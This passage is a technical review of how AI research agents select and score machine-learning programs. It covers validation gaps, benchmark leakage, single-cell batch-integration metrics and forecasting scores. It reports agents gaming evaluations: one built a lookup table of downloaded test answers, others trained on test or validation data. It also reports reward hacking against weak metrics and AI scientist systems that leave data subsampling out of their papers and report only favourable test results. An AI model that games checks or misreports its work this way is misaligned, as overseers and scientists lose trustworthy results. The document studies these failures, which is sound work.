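- A *search set* of 10% supplies the scores that steer the search.
- A *selection set* of another 10% decides which program to submit and plays no part before that.

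The agents never see the labels of the second and third parts. When an agent finishes a program, separate software runs it, grades it on the search set and returns only the score, so all programs are scored on the same items with the same code. The drawback is that the agents have 20% less training data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed features one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran each version three times on 30 MLE-bench competitions with the LLM Gemini 3.0 Pro. The table gives the average percentile rank, with standard errors between 3.4 and 4.3 points.

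| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Single LLM calls instead of agents that can debug their code | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Independent attempts that do not build on earlier programs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Self-reported scores instead of hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

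After 72 hours, the version with self-reported scores scored 19.7 points below the full system, a larger loss than from any other change. It was the only version that did not improve between 24 and 72 hours. In their text, the researchers put the benefit of hidden evaluation at 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, slightly less than the differences in their table. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system reached 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the best competing agent, which used one GPU.

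### Memorisation or noise?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then asked whether AIRA2 was overfitting its search set. If it were, submissions chosen by search-set score should get worse test results as the run continued, and those chosen by score on the untouched selection set should do much better. Instead, test results kept improving under both rules and differed only marginally between them. The oracle's lead over AIRA2's own choice was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72, and some of that lead is due to chance. The researchers conclude that noisy and inconsistent scoring, not memorisation of the validation data, caused the decline in earlier agents. They add that true overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

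This is good evidence that a fixed, hidden search set can remain reliable through a 72-hour search, but weaker evidence about what went wrong with the earlier agents. Under the old procedure, agents could see the validation labels, write the scoring code and change the split. Hidden evaluation prevented all three at once, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the problem. A version with a fixed split and an outside scorer, but with visible labels, would have isolated the effect of memorisation.

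Noise and overfitting are not entirely separate problems. If an agent tries many random splits and keeps the program with the most favourable one, the winning score suffers from selection bias even though the agent has memorised nothing. If later programs build on that one, the search is adapting to noise. The remedy for unequal scoring is to evaluate every program on the same splits, whereas memorisation would call for using the validation data less often.

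Hiding the test labels does not protect a benchmark when the answers are on the internet. The researchers also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, where it beat the best published result on 11. They then read the code and found problems with five of the 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the benchmark's public files, built a lookup table of the test answers and scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. For a language puzzle, it had trained on examples that were the test set. In the other three cases, it relied on pretrained models that had probably been trained on the benchmark or had been trained on a nearly identical task. The six results without these problems included four predictions of molecular properties, for which the agent trained its models from scratch. Comparing validation and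 test scores would not have exposed the lookup table, because a program that contains the test answers also scores well on the test.

### How the choice depends on the search method

A *harness* is the software around an LLM that organises its search, for example by deciding which program to improve next. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (October 2026), Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé compared harnesses using the same LLM, hardware and time budget. Their agent, Malena, runs as a single session for the full 24 hours, with a few tools for tracking time, background jobs and submissions. They compared it with four ways of organising separate sessions of up to six hours each. The table shows percentile ranks on 29 MLE-bench tasks with the open-weight model GLM 5.2.

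| Search method | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena, one long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each session improves the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each session improves the best program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| A formula balances strong and neglected programs | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

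Independent sessions wrote programs about as good as Malena's, judging by the scores of an oracle that picks the program with the best test result. Yet their submissions ranked five points lower, almost entirely because of which programs were chosen. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the validation scores were not comparable. One long session tends to reuse its own validation split, while each independent session creates a new one, so the harness compares scores from different splits. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods and not with the number of submissions, but they did not test this. Luck is another possible explanation, since a more varied pool of programs gives the oracle more chances to pick one that happened to score well on the test set.

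Running several agents in parallel had a similar effect, producing better candidates but also more misleading scores to choose from. On 14 of the harder tasks, three simultaneous Malena sessions raised the oracle's percentile rank from 69.3 to 71.8, but the rank of the submitted program rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. When the researchers let the three agents message each other, the submitted rank fell to 58.9 and the selection gap grew to almost 10 points.

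The study also found that selection losses as large as the 9 to 13 medal points reported by Toledo and colleagues still occurred in 2026, but their size depended heavily on the system. MLEvolve, an agent that searches a tree of programs, submits the one with the best reported validation score, which an LLM reads from the program's printed output. An oracle would have raised its medal rate from 39.2% to 50.0% with GLM 5.2, and by 13.3 points with each of two other recent models. AiScientist's agent compares its candidates itself before submitting, usually under a single validation scheme of its own design. The oracle would have raised AiScientist's medal rate by only 2.8 points with GLM 5.2, and Malena's by 2.5 points.

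### A direct test of hidden validation

Brilliantov and colleagues also tested hidden validation in independent sessions with a total budget of 12 hours. The harness set aside a fixed validation set whose answers the agents could not see. The selection gap was 4.5 percentile points, compared with 5.4 when agents made their own validation sets. However, the submitted programs ranked about one point lower with hidden validation, which left the agents less data to train on.

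This experiment and AIRA2, where hidden evaluation made a difference of 15 to 20 points, changed different things, which may explain why their results differ. In AIRA2 the scores also guided the search, so a falsely high early score could mislead everything that followed. Independent sessions do not build on each other, so a wrong score can only affect the final choice. In the smaller experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.4 to 5.9 points with hidden validation and from 3.7 to 7.4 without it, and Brilliantov and colleagues warn that they lack the statistical power for strong conclusions. Their data are consistent with a modest benefit or none for the final choice, and do not test the larger benefit claimed when scores guide the search.

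In a third method, the first session built a simple program with a carefully designed validation split, and all later sessions started from it. This produced the smallest gap, 2.0 points, but mainly because the best programs got worse. The oracle's rank dropped by almost 5 points and the submitted programs' rank by more than 1. A small gap is not a goal in itself, since an agent that writes only one program has no selection gap.

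The test scores also need checking. Four of the 30 MLE-bench competitions that Brilliantov and colleagues used had faulty data files, and all four are also among the 30 in the AIRA2 study. In three, the files given to the agent contained the test answers. For example, in a task on finding structures in kidney images, the folder of test images included the experts' outlines. In the fourth, agents lacked molecular data that the human competitors had received. The maintainers of MLE-bench knew of the faults but had postponed repairs to keep old leaderboard entries comparable. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the files for their comparison with published harnesses, including the medal rates above, but used the original files for the table of search methods and the test of hidden validation.

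### Two other measurements of the gap

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no control over scoring. Six agents worked on 18 machine-learning research tasks, and each used the LLM GPT-5.4 with a budget of 100 experiments per run. Shared software ran every experiment and showed the agent only the validation result. At the end, it ran a single test on the program with the best validation score.

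The researchers measured improvement on a scale where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores. Average test gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the agent. The average gap between validation and test gains ranged from 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2, a tree-search agent, to 0.045 for OpenEvolve, which evolves a population of programs. These gaps are absolute, so a program that did better on the test than in validation counts the same as one that did worse. Chance differences in either direction therefore add to the average, whereas they would mostly cancel in a signed average of validation gain minus test gain. Overfitting would raise the signed average, which can't be larger than the absolute one. Overfitting and selection bias together therefore inflated validation gains by at most 0.025 to 0.045 on average, and perhaps by much less. Across all 324 runs,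 the size of the gap had no significant correlation with the final test gain.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 895 programs that two agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks and compared them in pairs. The program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. An LLM that read the code and a description of the data, without running anything, picked the better program 61.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mismatches between validation and test rankings to distribution shift and overfitting to the validation data, but their comparison does not separate these causes from each other or from ordinary noise.

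A short calculation shows how much error the figure implies. If the differences in validation score and in test score between two programs follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the two scores agree on the winner with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

A probability of 72.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. If validation and test errors are independent and equally large, then 64% of the variance in the score differences is real and 36% is error. Such a figure can arise without overfitting. But the collection includes unfinished versions as well as polished ones, so the true differences must often be large, and on big datasets sampling error alone would rarely hide them. Inconsistent splits and faulty scoring code, the causes that Hambardzumyan and colleagues identified, would explain the figure better.

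The figure also covers all kinds of pairs. An agent near the end of its search has to choose among its best programs, which tend to be close in quality, so a validation score with the same errors would identify the best one less often.

### What fits into a few words cannot contain the validation set

Bertran and colleagues tested directly for memorisation, using the idea that successful strategies can be described briefly. A program that overfits a validation set must contain information about the particular items in that set. Storing the answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions takes up to 5,000 bits. A message of 32 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) can carry about 530 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If a second agent can match a model's performance from such a message without seeing the validation data, most of that performance cannot have come from memorised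 answers.

The proof counts possible messages, much as the proof for the Ladder counts possible sequences of answers. With a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens and a limit of *B* tokens, there are at most |*V*|^(*B*+1) messages, and this number takes the place of *k* in the formula for models fixed in advance. With probability 1 − *δ*, the validation score of the second agent's model differs from its true performance by at most

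√(((*B* + 1) × ln|*V*| + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*n*))

where *n* is the number of validation items and the score of each item lies between 0 and 1. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and *δ* = 0.05, this is 6 percentage points with 50,000 items and 20 points with 5,000. The guarantee is loose because it allows for every possible string of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. With only a few dozen items, as in some scientific problems, the formula gives an error above 1 and guarantees nothing.

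In the experiment, an "explorer" agent improved models on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. Each time it set a new validation record, another agent condensed its strategy into a short prompt. A fresh "reproducer" agent then received the prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. With prompts of at most 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 records. With an empty prompt it only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. One strategy for training a language model departed from the default settings in about 30 ways and still worked from a 16-token prompt. At 8 tokens performance collapsed, because the prompt left out details such as the batch size.

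The researchers also tested a variant of the Ladder in which the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, not its score. On all eight datasets, the explorer did as well as with full scores, or slightly better. Unlike the prompt experiment, this variant gives a guaranteed bound on the difference between validation and fresh data for the explorer's own models. With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, the bounds on the five classification tasks were between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, and the actual differences were between 0 and 1.9 points.

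Bertran and colleagues provoked overfitting to check that the test could detect it. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Many explorers began training on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 records the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer in all 38 cases. They also failed in 6 of the other 64, which would count as false alarms.

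The test therefore reliably catches blatant memorisation, but it has not been tried on subtler forms. It also works only if the LLM has no other source of information about the validation data, such as a copy in its training text. Some ways of cheating can be described briefly enough to pass. For example, "Download the answers from the public repository" is well under 32 tokens, and a reproducer with internet access could follow it. A shortcut that also works on new validation data, such as one that exploits a flaw in the metric, would pass too.

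### How far the findings conflict

Most of the disagreement about the size of the gap can be explained by whether all candidate programs were scored on the same validation items with the same code. Where they were, as in AIRA2 and FML-bench, the gaps were modest. The large gaps occurred where programs or separate sessions scored themselves by different methods. Malena also scored its own work but had only a small gap, which suggests that consistent scoring matters more than hiding the evaluation from the agent. This comparison is indirect, though, because Malena differs from the other systems in many other ways.

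The disagreement about causes is narrower. Toledo and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues, offered overfitting as an explanation without testing for it. The two studies that did test for it found almost none in ordinary runs, and Bertran and colleagues produced it only by revealing the validation examples. The evidence suggests that unequal and faulty scoring is the main cause of the gap in competitions of this kind. The smallest validation set in the compression study had 5,000 items, so the evidence is weaker for small datasets, where even a consistent score is noisy.

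Competitions have an outside grader who tests the final submission, but "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and then write papers about them, usually do not. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They found that the systems sometimes used only a subsample of the data they were given, without documenting this in the paper. The systems also favoured experiments with good test results when choosing what to report, which turns the test set into another validation set. Luo and colleagues detected such problems far more reliably from the code and full logs than from the finished paper. A reader with only the paper cannot tell whether the reported model was the best of 10 attempts or of 1,000, and so cannot judge how much of its score is due to luck.

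## Single-cell biology: when a higher score may not mean better biology

ERA beat published methods most often on batch integration, a data-cleaning step in single-cell biology for which nobody knows the correct output. Researchers instead judge a method by an average of indirect measures, and ERA raised that average well above the published record. In a Kaggle competition, a higher score on fresh data means better predictions because the organiser knows the true outcomes. In batch integration, how much biologists gain from a higher score depends on how well the measures track what they want.

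### What batch integration does

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the sequencing machine counts the RNA molecules from each gene. The result is a table with one row per cell and one column per gene, often with hundreds of thousands of rows. Biologists use these tables to identify cell types and to see how cells change in disease.

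The counts also depend on a laboratory's equipment and chemicals, so two laboratories that study the same tissue will get somewhat different numbers. These technical differences are called *batch effects*. A batch is a group of cells with a common origin, such as one laboratory or one donor. If a biologist pools the tables without correcting for batch effects, immune cells from one laboratory may look more like kidney cells from the same laboratory than like immune cells from the other.

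Batch integration is meant to remove technical differences from the data while keeping biological ones, and nearly 300 tools exist for it. These aims conflict. Leaving the data unchanged keeps all the biology but also all the batch effects, and giving every cell the same values removes both. Many methods produce an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that gives each cell a position, with similar cells close together.

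Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on Open Problems' *Batch integration* benchmark, a public leaderboard with six datasets and 13 metrics. Some metrics measure whether cells from different batches mix, while others use labels that came with the data to measure whether different cell types stay separate.

### How ERA tuned and tested its programs

The ERA team kept the benchmark's six datasets out of the search. They tuned on a separate but similar dataset from CELLxGENE Discover, a public collection of single-cell data. The dataset had to contain only healthy human cells, with at least 10 cell types, seven donors and two measurement techniques that also occur in the benchmark. Twenty-two datasets qualified, and the team picked one by hand.

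The team drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from it. Each search generated 500 programs in about seven hours and scored them on the first sample. For the basic methods, the team ran three searches and used the second sample to choose among the best program from each. They ran the chosen program on the benchmark only after this selection. The benchmark has 1,747,937 cells from sources including human immune tissue, diabetic kidneys and the mouse pancreas.

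The searches differed in the research idea the team put in the prompt. Nine ideas were summaries of methods already on the leaderboard, and a tenth came from TabVI, a published method without public code. An eleventh search was given no idea. The team then asked for a hybrid of every pair of these 11, and added 21 ideas from two AI research tools, Gemini Deep Research and AI co-scientist.

The team left out scANVI, a strong method on the leaderboard, because it trains on the same cell-type labels that the metrics use, which they regarded as leakage. They also left out six large pretrained models that did badly on the benchmark. Only one of the six scored better than a standard compression of the data with no integration.

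### From 78 measurements to one score

Thirteen metrics on six datasets give 78 measurements, each with its own natural range. To make them comparable, Open Problems runs several *control methods* whose quality is known in advance. A negative control does no integration. A positive control builds its output from the cell-type labels, which a real method may not use. For each dataset and metric, the scaled score is

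(raw score − lowest control score) / (highest control score − lowest control score)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. If the controls range from 0.50 to 0.90, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.25. The overall score is the average of the 78 scaled values.

The scaling magnifies differences on metrics that barely separate good methods from bad ones. If the controls range only from 0.94 to 0.98, a raw gain of 0.01 raises the scaled score as much as a gain of 0.10 did in the previous example. A search that maximises the average can therefore improve its result through tiny changes in a weak metric.

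A measurement that fails to compute counts as 0, the same as the worst control. The weakest of ERA's three searches for each of the methods BBKNN, TabVI and Scanorama produced programs that completed only 30, 45 and 57 of the 78 measurements, respectively. Even with perfect marks on every measurement they completed, these programs could have scored at most 0.38, 0.58 and 0.73.

The team points out that the search used only 20,000 cells, so it never selected against programs that run out of memory or time on larger datasets. The average benchmark dataset has about 291,000 cells, and testing on larger data exposed this distribution shift.

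Failed measurements reasonably count as zero, since a program that crashes on a large dataset is no help to its user, but the average score then reflects both how well a method performs and how often it finishes. A method with perfect scores on half the measurements and failures on the rest averages 0.5, and so does a mediocre method that always finishes. Published methods can fail too, so a new method may lead one of them partly because it finishes more often. To separate the two effects, Aygün and colleagues also compared methods on only the measurements that all of them had completed. In that comparison, 24 of the 55 hybrids beat both parents, 22 beat one and nine beat neither.

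### What ERA achieved

Of the 87 methods, 40 scored higher than every published method on the leaderboard.

| Source of the idea | Methods | Beat every published method |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, TabVI and no advice | 11 | 6 |
| Hybrids of two of those 11 | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 40 |

The best program improved on the top published method, ComBat, by 14%. ComBat adjusts each gene's values so that their average and spread are similar in every batch. The team had asked ERA for a version of a different method, BBKNN, which links each cell to its most similar cells within each batch. On its 429th attempt, ERA produced a program that applies ComBat first, then finds each cell's 10 most similar cells per batch in the corrected data and keeps the closest 50 overall.

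There is good evidence that this combination works, at least by the benchmark's standards. The team analysed the program's components and found that the ComBat step was critical. Adding the same step to the existing BBKNN software also improved its performance, so the gain doesn't depend on a quirk of ERA's code. The program equalled or beat the published BBKNN on all six datasets and on 11 of the 13 metrics.

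ERA still did better overall after the team automatically tuned the published methods' settings on the same training sample, so poor settings do not explain its advantage either. But the comparison was uneven because the tuning procedure got five trials for each adjustable setting. A method with six settings therefore got 30 trials, compared with ERA's 500 programs.

Luck is a more plausible explanation for some of the smaller wins. In the *Peer Review File*, the team puts the variation between repeated runs at around 5%. A 14% gain is well above that, but a method that beat the old record by 2% may not beat it again. One referee called the gains minimal for most of the winning methods and modest for the best. At the other end of the ranking, seven hybrids and two of the AI co-scientist ideas scored below a control that does no integration.

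### New data, same metrics

ERA's best programs kept their advantage on 1.7 million new cells, so overfitting to the 20,000 tuning cells cannot account for the result.

Proxy failure is different because a flaw in the metric affects scores on every dataset. Suppose a metric is higher when each cell type forms a compact, round cluster. A program that squeezes every group of cells into a ball will score higher on the first and second samples and on all six benchmark datasets, even if round clusters have no biological meaning.

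ERA was in a good position to find such flaws because the prompt for each search contained the code that calculates the metrics. The prompt used to get new ideas from Gemini Deep Research listed 12 metrics and included instructions to maximise their average and a request for a "SUPERHUMAN METHOD". According to a comment in the winning program, metrics "like ASW, LISI, PCR" will evaluate its embedding directly.

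The winning program follows the rules, which barred programs from using the cell-type labels. But the search optimised for the metrics, and the final test used metrics of the same kind. A stronger test would hold back some metrics as well as some data. For example, the search could use seven of the 13 metrics and the final comparison the other six. If the program's lead disappeared on those six, that would point to a flaw in the seven used for the search.

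### The referees' objections

The referee who assessed the single-cell work had more doubts about the benchmark than about the AI system. The first concern was the cell-type labels, which biologists often produce by running a clustering algorithm on the same kind of data and naming the clusters. Labels made this way are another model's output, not a clear ground truth. A new method scores well for agreeing with the earlier clustering even where that clustering was wrong, and may lose marks for correctly separating a cell type that the annotators missed.

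The second concern was that integrating this data probably removes real biological differences. If a laboratory divides one sample and sequences the halves on two machines, any difference between the halves is technical. But in CELLxGENE data the batches often come from different patients, who differ in age, genes and health. The ERA paper shows that the team counted batches by donor in the tuning data. A method that makes all donors look alike will score well on the mixing metrics. The tuning data came only from healthy people, which limits the problem there, but the benchmark includes a dataset on diabetic kidney disease, where differences between patients may be what a biologist wants to study.

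The referee added that these are faults of the benchmark in general and that the AI system "is simply improving the metric it was directed to improve". The ERA team's two published replies, from February and April 2026, do not address the report. The objection limits what can be concluded from the 14% gain, without casting doubt on the measurement itself. It applies equally to the human-written methods that ERA overtook.

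The referee who raised the possibility of score exploitation, usually called *reward hacking* in machine learning, also warned of spurious correlations. The team acknowledged the risk of reward hacking and cited the single-cell test set as a precaution, describing it as orders of magnitude larger than the search data and quite different from it. The test set is about 87 times as large as the sample that guided the search. "Quite different" is harder to reconcile with the paper, which says the team looked for tuning data with similar characteristics.

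The team also had experts read the code, and they judged that 31 of the 33 programs for the 11 basic methods followed the method in the prompt. One of the two exceptions was supposed to implement a method called LIGER but used ComBat instead. Two of the three searches without advice also ended up using ComBat. Reading the code does not show whether the biology in the output is right, because code for a harmful correction may look as sensible as code for a useful one.

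Another referee asked how a scientist should design a score. The team answered with an example from theoretical physics, where ERA searched for an exact formula for the radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical objects left over from the early universe. The score measured how closely each proposed formula matched a precise numerical calculation at random values of the physical parameters. A formula that matches everywhere is very likely to be correct, so that score is close to the real goal. Batch integration has no equivalent calculation to check results against.

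A referee complained that the manuscript contained little about failures, and the team replied in February 2026 that it had added a "Limitations and Failure Modes" section covering reward hacking when a metric is misaligned with its goal. Neither the updated paper nor the supplement by Aygün and colleagues that *Nature* published has such a section. The paper does discuss the risk that AI makes dangerous technical work easier, and the supplement mentions one search, on a simulated zebrafish brain, that found statistical shortcuts. Someone who read only the paper would not learn that the team considers reward hacking a real risk of its system.

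### A metric that cannot see a batch effect

*Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) showed that silhouette metrics, which are widely used, can give top scores to data with strong batch effects. Three of the 12 metrics in ERA's idea prompt are silhouette metrics. The paper appeared in *Nature Biotechnology*, and a preprint had been public since January 2025, before the ERA team announced its results.

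The *silhouette* is an old measure of how well a set of points divides into groups. For each cell, let *a* be its average distance to the other cells in its own group, and *b* its average distance to the cells in the nearest other group. The cell's silhouette is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A value near 1 means the cell is in a tight group far from the others. A value near 0 means two groups overlap, and a value near −1 means the cell is probably in the wrong group.

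Statisticians designed the silhouette to help choose the number of clusters in a single dataset. Single-cell researchers adapted it for two other purposes. To check that cell types stay apart, they treat each type as a group and rescale the average silhouette to (*s* + 1) / 2. To check that batches mix, they take the cells of one type, treat each batch as a group and calculate 1 − |*s*|. Batches should overlap, so a silhouette of 0 gets the top score of 1.

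The second version fails because *b* measures the distance only to the *nearest* other group. Suppose two hospitals each contribute two samples of the same cell type, and an integration method mixes each hospital's two samples perfectly but leaves the hospitals far apart. Let the average distance between cells be 1 within a hospital and 10 between hospitals. For a cell in the first sample, *a* is 1. The nearest other group is the second sample from the same hospital, so *b* is also 1. The silhouette is therefore 0 and the method gets the maximum score, even though the difference between the hospitals is as large as before.

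Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated this situation with four samples. The metric gave 0.98 both to data with a strong batch effect and to data with none, but only 0.96 to data with a mild one. A search guided by this metric alone could therefore reject a program that partly removed a strong batch effect.

They also propose a fix that defines *b* as the average distance to the cells in all the other batches. In the two-hospital example, with samples of equal size, *b* is then (1 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 7.

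| Result of the integration | *a* | *b*, nearest batch | Score | *b*, all other batches | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals far apart | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.14 |
| All four samples mixed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The full version of the repaired metric, called BRAS, also measures distance differently, using the angle between cells' positions, which helps distinguish good results from bad ones.

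A separate weakness of the cell-type version is that it favours compact, round clusters. In another simulation, three embeddings that were equally valid biologically scored between 0.77 and 0.93. In a third, three very different situations all scored 0.65, including one with strong batch effects and one that simply had two similar cell types.

The same failures occurred on real data. In a set of four samples from two sites, the batch metric gave higher scores to embeddings with stronger batch effects. On an atlas of the human breast, it ranked the embeddings in reverse order, with the worst integration first. On a lung atlas, the order was right but the scores barely differed. The cell-type version worked on the breast atlas, but in the four-sample set it scored a partly integrated embedding almost the same as an unintegrated one. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio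 journals that had used silhouettes to evaluate batch removal, and they urge researchers to stop using the unadjusted versions.

If the 12 metrics in ERA's prompt had equal weight, silhouettes made up a quarter of the average that the ideas were meant to maximise. The other metrics included two measures of agreement between clusters and cell-type labels, ARI and NMI, which ranked methods reliably in Rautenstrauch and Ohler's tests. A program that leads on 11 of 13 metrics is unlikely to owe its whole lead to silhouettes. The smaller wins are more doubtful, because a modest gain on a few poor metrics could lift a method above the old record. Replacing the batch silhouette with BRAS and rescoring all 87 methods would help show how much ERA's result depends on the batch silhouette.

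### Evaluations from outside the benchmark

ERA's best program combines ComBat and BBKNN, but in a separate study, *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) found that both methods introduce detectable artifacts into the data. Three other methods, MNN, SCVI and LIGER, often altered the data considerably. Only Harmony did well in all their tests, and it is the only method they recommend.

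On the Open Problems leaderboard, by contrast, ComBat was the best published method. Both findings can be right, because the leaderboard measures how well batches mix and labelled cell types separate in the output, while Antonsson and Melsted looked for unwanted changes introduced by the correction itself. They did not test ERA's combination, which might behave better or worse than either of its two steps alone. Still, ComBat turned up repeatedly in ERA's searches, even when the prompt did not ask for it. Either it is an unusually good first step, or the leaderboard's metrics do not penalise the damage that Antonsson and Melsted detected.

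Researchers have not settled on which metrics to use. Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* that existing metrics capture only part of what makes an integration good and often rest on unstated assumptions. They propose an additional metric. Averaging many metrics gives some protection, since a program has to do well on most of them, but it does not correct a fault they share, such as dependence on the same cell-type labels.

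### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A public competition in 2025 showed how people respond when a biological score has a loophole. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, asked entrants to predict how silencing one gene affects human stem cells. *Virtual Cell Challenge* (Roohani and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Arc silenced 300 genes, one at a time, and measured the activity of all the other genes in about 300,000 cells. Entrants received the results for 150 of the silenced genes. Arc used another 50 to score entries on a live leaderboard and the last 100 to decide the final ranking.

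Unlike batch integration, this task has measured answers. The difficulty is to decide what counts as close to them, since each answer consists of thousands of numbers. Arc used three metrics:

- The *differential expression score* checks how many of the genes that really changed were also on the entrant's list of changed genes.
- The *perturbation discrimination score* checks whether a prediction is closer to the true result for the right silenced gene than to the results for other silenced genes.
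- The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the mistakes.

Arc scaled each metric against a baseline that predicts the same average response every time. Any result worse than the baseline's scored zero, and the overall score was the average of the three metrics. Once an entrant's absolute error was worse than the baseline's, increasing that error further did not lower the overall score. Entrants found that they could give up on that metric and exaggerate their predictions to score higher on the other two.

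Exaggerating a prediction can improve its discrimination score. Suppose silencing gene A changes two other genes by +2 and 0, and silencing gene B changes them by 0 and +0.5. A model underestimates the effect of silencing A and predicts +0.4 and 0. The score adds up the differences gene by gene, so this prediction is 1.6 away from the true result for A and 0.9 away from the result for B. It counts as a failure because it is closer to B. If the entrant multiplies the prediction by 50, it becomes +20 and 0. It is then 18 away from A and 20.5 away from B, so it counts as a success.

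The inflated prediction makes no biological sense, and its average error has risen from 0.8 to 9 per gene. It adds no information to the cautious prediction. When predictions are very large, the comparison depends only on whether each gene goes up or down, so multiplying the predictions removes the penalty for caution. The 100 final genes could not be used to detect this trick, because it works equally well on any gene.

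Arc responded by adding a Generalist Prize for performance across a broader set of metrics, which makes a loophole in any one metric less useful. Removing the floor at zero would have closed this loophole more directly, but a very bad score on one metric could then have determined an entrant's rank.

### Simple baselines for predicting gene perturbations

Other studies in 2025 compared complex models of gene silencing and activation with trivial predictions. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, first trained on large collections of single-cell data.

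One test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other pairs. The baseline added the two single-gene effects. If activating one gene raises a third gene's expression by 1 unit and activating another raises it by 2, the baseline predicts an increase of 3 for the pair. Every deep-learning model made larger errors than this baseline, which needs no training on pairs.

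In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of perturbing genes whose perturbation was not in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that made the same prediction for every gene, the average of the training results. A prediction that contains no information about the perturbed gene can therefore get a respectable score on this task, although the comparison does not prove that the deep models had learned nothing.

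In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that deep-learning models do not outperform simple baselines. They argue that several common metrics barely distinguish an excellent prediction from an uninformative one, particularly when most perturbations have weak effects. They find that deep-learning models outperform the simple baselines on metrics that make this distinction clearly.

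The disagreement is largely about which errors matter. Most genes hardly respond to a typical perturbation, so any model that predicts little change has a low average error across all genes. A metric that focuses on the genes that do respond gives more credit for specific predictions, but it may miss false alarms among the other genes. An automated search would select for whichever behaviour its metric rewards. Before starting a search, researchers can score a trivial baseline and a near-perfect prediction, such as a repeat of the same experiment. If the two scores are close, the search will rank thousands of programs by differences that have little to do with biology.

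## Forecasting hospital admissions and other time series: from past data to live tests

Forecasts are easier to judge than batch integration because the true values eventually become known. In 2025 ERA's programs beat the CDC-coordinated ensemble at predicting past COVID-19 admissions. Google then submitted live forecasts for the winter of 2025–26, and it reports that these also did well. The results on past data are harder to interpret because ERA had information that the competing teams lacked at the time.

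The competing forecasts come from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where dozens of teams from universities, companies and government submit predictions every week. Each team predicts new hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. Each prediction consists of 23 *quantiles* instead of a single number. If the 90% quantile is 130, the team estimates a 90% chance of 130 admissions or fewer. The hub combines the submissions into an ensemble, which is hard to beat because the errors of different models partly cancel.

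### How the Weighted Interval Score works

The hub grades forecasts with the *Weighted Interval Score* (WIS), where lower is better. The score treats the quantiles as a median and a set of intervals around it. An 80% interval, for example, runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, and the outcome should fall inside it 80% of the time. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should miss the outcome with probability *α*, the interval score is

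IS = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. A forecaster therefore pays for wide intervals and pays much more for missing. WIS combines *K* such intervals with the error of the median *m*, where *y* is the outcome:

WIS = (½ × |*y* − *m*| + sum of (*α*/2) × IS over all intervals) / (*K* + ½)

The hub's 23 quantiles give a median and 11 intervals, but a smaller example needs only one interval. Suppose two teams both predict a median of 100 admissions. The cautious team's 80% interval is 80 to 130, and the confident team's is 95 to 105. If 140 patients arrive, the cautious team's interval score is 50 + 10 × 10 = 150, and its WIS is (20 + 0.1 × 150) / 1.5, or 23.3.

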